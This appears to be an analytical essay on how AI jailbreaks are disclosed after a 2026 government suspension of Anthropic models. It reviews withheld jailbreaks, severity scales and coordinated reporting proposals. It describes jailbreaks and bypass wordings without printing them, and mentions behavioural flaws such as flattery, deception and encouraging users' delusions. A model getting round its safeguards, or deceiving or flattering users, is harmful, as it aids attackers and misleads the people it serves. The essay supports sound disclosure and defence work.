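According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many experts consider impossible at present. The government eventually accepted less than that. Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models, and began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a severity scale for jailbreaks.

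The new classifier flags harmless coding requests more often, and users had already complained that the first version was too restrictive, as The Decoder noted. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris called these false positives "friendly fire". She had written in June that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse for defenders. By Anthropic's figures, the company could block the particular technique, but doing so made the model worse for defenders, roughly as she had predicted.

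The effects also reached other developers. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 Sol to only about 20 organisations approved by the White House, according to Steptoe. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* quotes OpenAI objecting to such a process becoming "the long-term default". In *GPT-5.6*, the commentator Mowshowitz guessed that the White House had misunderstood which risks mattered for Sol, as it had for Fable 5.

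### Why Pliny held back a jailbreak

On 24 July Pliny announced a universal jailbreak and withheld it for a disclosure period, saying he feared more model bans. Two years earlier he had posted his GPT-4o jailbreak on the day of the model's release. It is unclear whether he later published the new jailbreak, or whether a fix came first.

Pliny's reason for waiting fits his objection to safeguards, since a ban restricts users far more than any safeguard does. Until June 2026, the worst result he could expect from publishing a jailbreak was that the developer would strengthen its safeguards. Now his followers might lose access to the model. A hobbyist who publishes to impress other users has good reason to avoid being blamed for that loss.

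There are signs of such blame after the Amazon report. An Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that employees were joking that their company had "snitched" on Anthropic, while others regretted never getting to use Fable 5. But the jokes were about a company that had told the government about a jailbreak, not someone who had published one.

The order followed a private report. Pliny had already made his June claim about Fable 5 in public, but neither Anthropic nor reporters covering the order have named that claim as the cause. The episode is therefore weak evidence that publishing a jailbreak leads to a ban.

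Withholding a jailbreak can still help, because it gives the developer time to block the method before officials hear about it. The source close to the government told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the jailbreak or pause access. If that is true, an embargo protects a model only if the developer acts during it and nobody else who knows about the jailbreak tells the White House first.

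Pliny also had something to gain from waiting, because he could take credit for a universal jailbreak without giving outsiders the means to check it. His decision alone does not establish a norm, even though he has a large following. Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August that many jailbreakers still chose to publish their findings on X.

### A comparison with the worms of 2001 to 2003

The Code Red, Nimda and Slammer worms persuaded some people in software security, including Scott Culp and David Litchfield, that publishing exploits could do serious harm. The Fable 5 suspension was similar in one respect, because it made at least one prominent jailbreak researcher take account of a consequence he had previously been able to ignore.

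The harm was very different from that of the worms, which damaged computers and in some cases contained published code that investigators could identify. No known attack used Amazon's technique, and the disruption in June came from the government's order. Withholding an exploit makes a worm harder to write, but withholding a jailbreak has a much less certain effect on a government, whose decision may also depend on its relations with the developer and on who else has contacted officials.

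This uncertainty could make finders too cautious. When the danger lies in publishing an exploit, a finder can withhold it and still warn users. But a finder who fears a ban may not even disclose that a jailbreak exists, because officials could react to the announcement alone. Pliny took that risk by publicly announcing that a universal jailbreak existed.

The suspension's effect may also fade sooner than that of the worms. Five worms struck within about a year, and Slammer followed in 2003, so people who dismissed the first one soon had more evidence. The US government has suspended Fable 5 once, for 18 days. If it never does anything similar again, Pliny and others will have less reason to hold back, even though the danger from a published weapons jailbreak does not depend on what officials do.

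The worms also put pressure on vendors. So far, the suspension has changed Anthropic's behaviour more clearly than finders' behaviour. Anthropic set up a team to monitor important channels around the clock for jailbreak reports, and opened its unpaid programme for cyber jailbreaks on HackerOne. Among finders, the best-known change is Pliny's decision in July. Transluce adopted its 60-day policy in August, but the timing alone does not show that the suspension influenced it.

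### Reasons to stop reporting

Fear of a ban could also lead researchers to tell nobody. Anthropic has promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks, so a finder who reports one to the company may also be reporting it to officials. Notifying the government is reasonable when a jailbreak helps people make biological weapons, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want NDAs to let finders notify government bodies. But a finder who expects officials to overreact may stay silent to keep the model available, which leaves the jailbreak unfixed for any attacker who finds it.

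Security professionals have another reason to stay silent, because they use these models at work. If a defender finds a wording that gets Fable 5 to check a program it would otherwise refuse to examine, reporting it would probably lead Anthropic to block it, and the defender would have to use Opus 4.8 instead. Moussouris has seen rules meant for attackers obstruct defenders before. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls, restricted "intrusion software" in language so broad that it covered vulnerability disclosure. She was part of the US expert group that spent years negotiating exemptions.

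Companies could also misuse reports. A developer that finds a jailbreak in a competitor's model might gain more by calling an official than by warning the competitor. Axios does not name the companies that called in June, and there is no evidence that they had this motive. But the order showed that private calls can help take a competitor's best model off the market within about a day. Developers may respond by giving other companies' researchers less access for testing.

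Researchers who decide not to report a jailbreak rarely announce it, so it is hard to know whether any of this has happened. Public findings continued, including the seven jailbreaks that a researcher and CERT staff described in July. By August somebody had found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that capable red-teamers may already be opting out, but their example is a comment about the NDA for a biology bounty that OpenAI announced in April, before Fable 5 existed.

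## Attempts to write common rules for jailbreak reports

When Anthropic and US officials disagreed in June 2026 about how dangerous Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 was, they had no agreed scale for measuring its severity. Software security has had a common severity score since the mid-2000s, and it also has a shared catalogue of flaws and neutral coordinators who pass reports to vendors. Academics, government agencies and developers have proposed AI versions of all three, but most of these were still drafts or demonstrations in late 2026.

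### Numbers, scores and coordinators in software

Before CVE, two security companies might use different names for the same flaw, and their customers had to work out whether they faced one problem or two. CVE gives each flaw a number, so an administrator who finds CVE-2014-0160 (Heartbleed) in both a vendor's advisory and a scanner's results knows that they refer to the same flaw. According to Cattell and colleagues, a full entry in the US National Vulnerability Database also identifies the affected products, the type of weakness and the severity.

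MITRE runs the catalogue but lets other organisations assign numbers within their own areas. The Apache Software Foundation, for example, is the first to handle reports about its own projects. Finders who disagree with its decision can appeal to MITRE, so the organisation responsible for the software does not have the last word on whether to recognise a flaw.

The severity score, from 0 to 10, comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). It depends on factors such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network and how much damage a successful attack does. An administrator with a hundred patches to install can use it to decide where to start. The score is only a rough guide, and vendors sometimes argue for a lower number, but publishing it gives finders and vendors a definite figure to discuss. At a forum the CVE Program (2026) held in July, participants stressed that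 an organisation also needs to consider whether attackers can exploit a flaw in practice and whether its own systems are exposed.

The third element comes from CERT/CC, which many of Bugtraq's early members distrusted. CERT/CC can contact many vendors about one flaw, and its 45-day disclosure deadline means a vendor can't keep the flaw secret by ignoring the report.

### Why jailbreaks are hard to number

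A catalogue is only useful if people can tell whether two reports describe the same thing. Programmers can usually trace a software flaw to the faulty code, but two people may jailbreak a model using the same trick in different words, and a developer could reasonably count their reports as one jailbreak or two. It is also hard to say which product is affected, because developers often change hosted models without showing users a version number.

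In 2024 Cattell and colleagues named only two CVE entries for machine-learning systems. Researchers who had fooled a malware detector made by the security company Cylance got a public vulnerability note from CERT, but no CVE number. Vendors have since accepted CVE numbers for some prompt injection flaws in coding agents, where an attack can damage a user's files or leak their data. Most jailbreaks still don't fit the CVE definition well. The CVE Program may not want them either, because AI tools are already finding so many software flaws that the forum's participants described heavier workloads at every stage, including assigning numbers.

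*Position* (2024) argues that adapting existing processes to AI security is "doomed to fail", partly because nobody has settled who is responsible for fixing a vulnerability in an AI system. Suppose a bank builds a chatbot on another company's model and somebody jailbreaks it. The bank could add a filter or the model's developer could retrain it, and each might think the other should act. This is a real difficulty, but "doomed" seems too strong. Software has long supply chains too, and Project Zero now announces reports early partly because product makers are slow to pass on other companies' fixes. Most of the AI proposals also avoid the numbering problem by concentrating on severity, reporting forms and coordination.

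### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that if a class of security problems will never be fully solved, organisations need a common way to score severity so they can decide which cases to deal with first.

Anthropic published a draft score, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, after Fable 5 returned in July 2026. It was working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies in Project Glasswing, its cyber defence programme, as Quartz (2026) reported. Anthropic wanted developers and governments to be able to discuss jailbreaks in the same terms. The scale has four axes:

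| Axis | What it measures | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools and information they already have | Nothing new | Expert-level output, or much faster work for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different ones |
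| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack | The user has to do most of the work | The model does most of the work |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

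Capability gain and ease of weaponisation concern different kinds of expertise. A jailbreak scores higher on capability gain if it helps professional hackers as well as novices. Its ease of weaponisation depends on how much skill with language models it takes to use. A jailbreak could be very useful to expert hackers but so awkward to use that few of them could make it work. Unreliable answers reduce capability gain, because the attacker needs hacking expertise to pick out the good ones.

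The grader starts with capability gain, which has a maximum of 4. If the score is zero, grading stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Otherwise the grader adds the four scores, and the total determines the level:

| Level | Name |
|---|---|
| CJS-0 | None, or informational |
| CJS-1 | Low |
| CJS-2 | Medium |
| CJS-3 | High |
| CJS-4 | Critical |

Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below, so a CJS-4 jailbreak is much more than twice as bad as a CJS-2.

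A grader who thinks the calculated level understates the danger can raise it, but nobody can lower it. Anthropic gives three example reasons to raise it: the jailbreak has produced one especially dangerous result, the developer has no quick way to block it, or it becomes much worse when combined with other unfixed jailbreaks.

The grader needs this discretion because very different jailbreaks can have the same total score. A jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on the other three axes totals 4, as does one that scores 1 on all four. But the first gives experts a severe new capability, while the second gives attackers a little help with several things. If the first had revealed a critical, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software, the grader could raise its level even though the technique was narrow.

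### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Log4Shell, a flaw in a component that a huge number of Java programs use to keep logs, became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines that somebody had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find the flaw when no other tool or model could. The scale rates this jailbreak as severe because it would have given an attacker something they couldn't get any other way.

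Now suppose somebody jailbreaks a current model and it finds Log4Shell in an old program. Every scanner already detects the flaw, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The model has done the same thing in both cases, but attackers now have other ways to find the flaw.

A CVSS base score does not fall as time passes. Log4Shell still has the maximum score of 10, because the flaw is as dangerous as ever on an unpatched machine. Anthropic's scale instead measures what a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing options. That is more useful for deciding whether to take a model offline, since doing so achieves little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere.

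Anthropic uses a similar comparison to decide what Fable 5 should refuse. It aims to block searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find. In principle it would allow easier searches, but its wide safety margin still blocks many of them.

The comparison is a sensible rule, but it does not come from a neutral party, and it also favours Anthropic's side of the June dispute. If Anthropic's tests were right and weaker public models could match what Amazon's researchers got, the jailbreak that led to the suspension apparently added no capability and would count as merely informational.

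The draft has a weakness when one jailbreak works on several models. Anthropic's baseline can include "comparable publicly deployed resources". If a jailbreak works on five equally capable models, each developer could point to the other four and claim that attackers gain nothing from jailbreaking its own model. Anthropic's wording does not clearly rule this out. The obvious remedy is to include in the baseline only what other models will do without a jailbreak.

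### Developers as their own graders

Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale and want other developers to join the work and extend it to other catastrophic risks. They object mainly to developers grading reports about their own products, usually by private rules. A finding that one company considers top severity "might barely raise an eyebrow" at another.

A published scale at least lets an outside expert see which questions the developer should have answered. But someone still has to choose the scores, and the floor rule does not stop a developer from choosing low ones, since it applies only after scoring. A zero on capability gain ends the grading, and this is the hardest axis for an outsider to check, because it requires knowing exactly what the jailbreak produced and testing whether other tools can match it.

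Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest letting finders appeal to an independent expert. The developer could overrule the expert only with approval from its leadership, and would have to include these decisions in published statistics. A developer could still reject a grade it thought was wrong, but doing so often would hurt its reputation.

0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme, has a competing score, described in its *Jailbreak Evaluation*. It rates jailbreaks from 0 to 10 by how many models and vendors they affect, how well they work across subjects, and how dangerous the resulting answers are. Automated tests grade the answers. According to Thal's *JEF Framework Expansion* (2026), each test produces a score from 0 to 100 for how much prohibited content the model gave, and by March the tests covered illicit drugs, chemical and biological threats, genetic manipulation and copyright violations. 0DIN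 accepts a bounty submission for the anthrax test if it scores at least 70 percent.

0DIN's score is quicker to calculate than Anthropic's and depends less on a developer's judgement. It also counts the number of vendors affected, which none of Anthropic's axes measures directly. But its test for prohibited content does not check whether the attacker could have found the same material in a library, so a jailbreak could score well without giving an attacker anything new. Anthropic's approach is therefore better for an official judging how much danger a model has added, though 0DIN's is better for a buyer comparing submissions.

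In November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's axes. A common scale would make it harder for each company to invent its own standard, but it would not answer the objection about self-grading unless someone outside the companies could check the results.

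### Coordinated flaw disclosure

The earliest of the broader proposals, by Cattell and colleagues, began with how to decide whether a model's behaviour is a flaw. They wanted each developer to publish an extended model card, a document stating what its system is for and which known problems it does not intend to fix within the next year. Behaviour that violates the card would count as a flaw. The finder would submit examples, and the developer would check whether they support the claim and fall within the card's scope.

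If the developer rejects the report, the finder can appeal to an independent panel. The developer can show the panel confidential data, for instance to prove that the finder picked unrepresentative examples. A panel could settle the dispute without a public fight, whereas in software, finders whose reports are rejected often have little choice but to go public.

The proposal would let the same report count as a flaw in one model and not in another. A jailbreak would violate the card of a chatbot sold as safe for children, but not that of a basic model released with an explicit warning that it has no protections. This is fair to developers who are honest about what they are releasing. It also rewards vague or modest promises, because a developer could exclude all jailbreaks by listing them as a known problem. Cattell and colleagues partly address this by letting the panel consider widespread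 uses that the card left out. The panel could also recommend publishing a problem outside the card's scope if its potential impact is serious enough.

### A coordination centre and the UK principles

The 2025 proposal that Longpre and Appel describe relies less on the developer's promises. Finders would fill in a standard report covering the system, the time, how to reproduce the flaw and which policies it violates. They would also report how often the model gives the bad answer, because a single failure may be a fluke. A Disclosure Coordination Center would pass the report to everyone who might need to act, including companies that have built products on the model.

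For sensitive flaws, the centre would set the publication date and decide whether to grant developers' requests for more time. This is close to what CERT/CC does for software, though the centre would cover a wider range of flaws.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute took a more cautious approach in the institute's *From bugs to bypasses* (2025). They advised developers who run programmes for reporting safeguard bypasses, their term for jailbreaks and similar attacks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the main principles are that developers should define the scope clearly, deal with known weaknesses before inviting outsiders, and make reports easy to track and reproduce.

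Kate S of the National Cyber Security Centre and Robert Kirk of the institute warned that handling reports could be expensive and that having a programme does not by itself make a model safer. They left open several of the hardest questions, including how to judge severity without knowing where a model will be used, how companies should cooperate on jailbreaks that transfer between models, and how public a programme should be. The principles therefore help a developer that has already decided to accept reports, but offer little help to a finder if the developer refuses to publish.

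Formal standards have also begun to cover the subject. ETSI, a European standards organisation, published a security standard for AI in late 2025. Woolslayer (2026) writes in *Europe's New AI Security Standard* that the newest standards emphasise continuous disclosure and testing after a model's release, rather than a single check before it. Woolslayer works for HackerOne, which sells such services.

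### FLARE-AI and CERT/CC

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Only three accepted anonymous reports. MITRE's form had 53 fields, while the form for OpenAI's bug bounty had seven. Longer forms deter finders, but short ones often leave out what developers need, which may include the model's exact version, the mode it was in, and whether the finder used the company's website or another firm's product. Most of the forms asked only for the model's name or left the rest to an open text box.

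Someone who finds a flaw in a dozen companies' models may need a day or more to report it to each company, according to Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. FLARE-AI is a web form meant to replace this repeated work. It has six required questions and adds optional ones where relevant. It then suggests which developers, coordinators and incident databases should receive the report, and the finder makes the final choice.

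The form deals separately with child sexual abuse material, which may be illegal to possess even as evidence of a flaw. It raises the issue at the start and directs finders to the appropriate authorities instead of accepting the material. Only one of the 12 systems surveyed gave any guidance on this.

One of the places FLARE-AI can send reports is VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to coordinate the disclosure of software vulnerabilities. Carnegie Mellon University says staff from CERT/CC and a related AI response team will review the reports and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also issue CVE numbers and public notes. Many of the AI researchers Longpre and colleagues spoke to did not know about CERT/CC, which has almost four decades of experience. FLARE-AI lets such researchers reach it without having heard of it.

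It is less certain what CERT/CC will do with an ordinary jailbreak. Under FLARE-AI, any behaviour that allows a violation of an explicit or implicit policy is a flaw, but it can receive a CVE number only if it harms confidentiality, integrity or availability. CERT/CC could coordinate a jailbreak report without assigning a CVE number, but it has no authority to make a developer respond. FLARE-AI launched on 1 July 2026 as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations.

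### The clearinghouse proposal

Barton-Cooper and Gleave call FLARE-AI a first step towards the clearinghouse they want. The clearinghouse would accept jailbreak reports all year, grade them on a common scale, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. An embargo would give the developers a reasonable period to fix the problem. Afterwards, the clearinghouse would help the finder publish an account of the work and would pay them a bounty from a fund supplied by the developers. It would also publish figures on each model's jailbreaks and how long they took to fix.

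This would let finders report to many companies without breaching an NDA, and it would stop a company from burying a finding it disliked. The statistics would also help people choose a sensible embargo.

The plan depends on developers to pay for the bounties and help write the grading rules. A developer unhappy with its grades could threaten to leave, so the clearinghouse would need reliable funding from elsewhere or enough members to withstand losing one. The clearinghouse would check finders' identities, which makes sense for people handling weapons jailbreaks but might deter someone like Pliny, who works under a pseudonym. After the Fable 5 order, some finders may also worry about a system that notifies governments before a fix is ready.

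### Transluce and the AEF-1 standard

Transluce adopted its own disclosure policy without waiting for a central organisation. Like RFPolicy, the policy is a rule for finders, so Transluce can follow it without anyone's permission. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard requires evaluators to have such a policy but, as Transluce describes it, does not specify a number of days, so another evaluator could presumably choose a period other than Transluce's 60 days.

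Transluce gives the affected developer advance notice of universal jailbreaks and other grave safeguard weaknesses, and may warn other developers if the flaw seems likely to affect their models too. For behavioural flaws such as flattery or deception, it considers whether a specific fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would help the public. For example, if a chatbot encourages users' delusions, publishing at once can help people choose a safer product while giving attackers almost nothing they can use.

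Two exceptions address problems specific to AI. Transluce may permanently withhold details that would mainly help attackers, especially for models with public weights, which cannot be recalled. It may also withhold some of its attack prompts from the developer, so that it can test whether a fix removes the underlying weakness or only blocks the prompts the developer received. This is a good way to catch partial fixes, although a developer might complain that it cannot fix attacks it has not seen.

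The proposals differ most in how much control they leave to the developer:

| Proposal | What counts | Who receives the report | Who decides on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cattell and colleagues, 2024 | Behaviour outside the intent and scope in the model card | The developer, with appeal to a panel | Not fully settled, but the panel can recommend publication in unusual cases |
| Longpre and Appel, 2025 | A wide range of safety, security and trustworthiness flaws | A coordination centre, which informs everyone affected | The centre, for sensitive flaws |
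| UK principles, 2025 | Safeguard bypasses | The developer | Left open |
| FLARE-AI, July 2026 | Any flaw, vulnerability, hazard or incident | Organisations the finder selects | Depends on the recipient; CERT/CC can arrange disclosure |
| Barton-Cooper and Gleave, August 2026 | Jailbreaks | A clearinghouse, which informs developers and governments | The clearinghouse, after a limited embargo |
| Transluce, August 2026 | Security vulnerabilities, with separate treatment for behavioural flaws | The affected developer, and sometimes others | Transluce, generally within 60 days for security vulnerabilities |

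### Sharing between developers

A developer that receives a report of a transferable jailbreak could warn its competitors directly. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged an agreement among its members to share information for this purpose. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to use the agreement heavily and to publish how much they use it.

That request suggests there were no useful public figures in August 2026. Outsiders cannot tell how often Forum members exchange jailbreaks. Amazon warned Anthropic about its Fable 5 finding in June, but it did so directly, according to press accounts, so the episode is not evidence that the Forum's channel works. Longpre and colleagues found that organisations receiving AI flaw reports do not share them with others by default.

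Developers have some reason to take part, since each could learn about attacks before they reached its own model. But a company that shares a serious jailbreak admits a weakness to its competitors, and the Fable 5 order showed how much damage a competitor's call to the government might do. Without revealing any methods, the Forum could publish how many jailbreaks its members shared and how long other members took to block them. Until it does, someone who reports a jailbreak to one member company cannot assume that the others will hear about it.

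### Who wrote the rules

Apart from 0DIN's score, the severity scales come from developers or their industry body. Anthropic wrote its draft with help from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and asked academics, civil society and others only for comments by email. Developers may soon write more of the rules. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch a safety standards body without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It is not known whether that body will deal with jailbreak reports.

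People who find flaws had more influence over the reporting proposals. Sven Cattell belongs to AI Village, a community that holds red-teaming events at DEF CON. Zhu and colleagues say hundreds of red-teamers there helped test the ideas behind coordinated flaw disclosure. The 2025 proposal had 34 authors from 24 organisations, including HackerOne, Bugcrowd, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. According to the trade magazine Professional Security, the UK principles drew on the AI Security Institute's experience of judging a public red-teaming contest run by the company Gray Swan. Contestants supplied evidence for the principles, a much smaller role than writing them.

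FLARE-AI best documents who was consulted. The 49 experts included 14 academics, nine people who worked for AI developers and three who worked for bug bounty platforms. Red-teamers and security researchers tested the form by reporting real flaws they had found earlier. These testers wanted a simple form, while the people who would receive the reports wanted more detail. The form has few required questions, which suggests that the testers got much of what they asked for.

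Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks, and so has Gleave's organisation, so jailbreakers did propose the clearinghouse. But they are AI safety professionals who already accept that some methods should stay secret. The consultation list for FLARE-AI is arranged by employer or institution and includes no hobbyist group such as BASI, although some people on it may jailbreak models in their spare time.

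Pliny has mainly demanded that companies release the data they collect from red-teamers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential, which is reasonable for weapons jailbreaks. But there is no sign that Pliny or others who usually post their full prompts had a say in the proposal, and they can keep posting on X whether or not developers adopt it.
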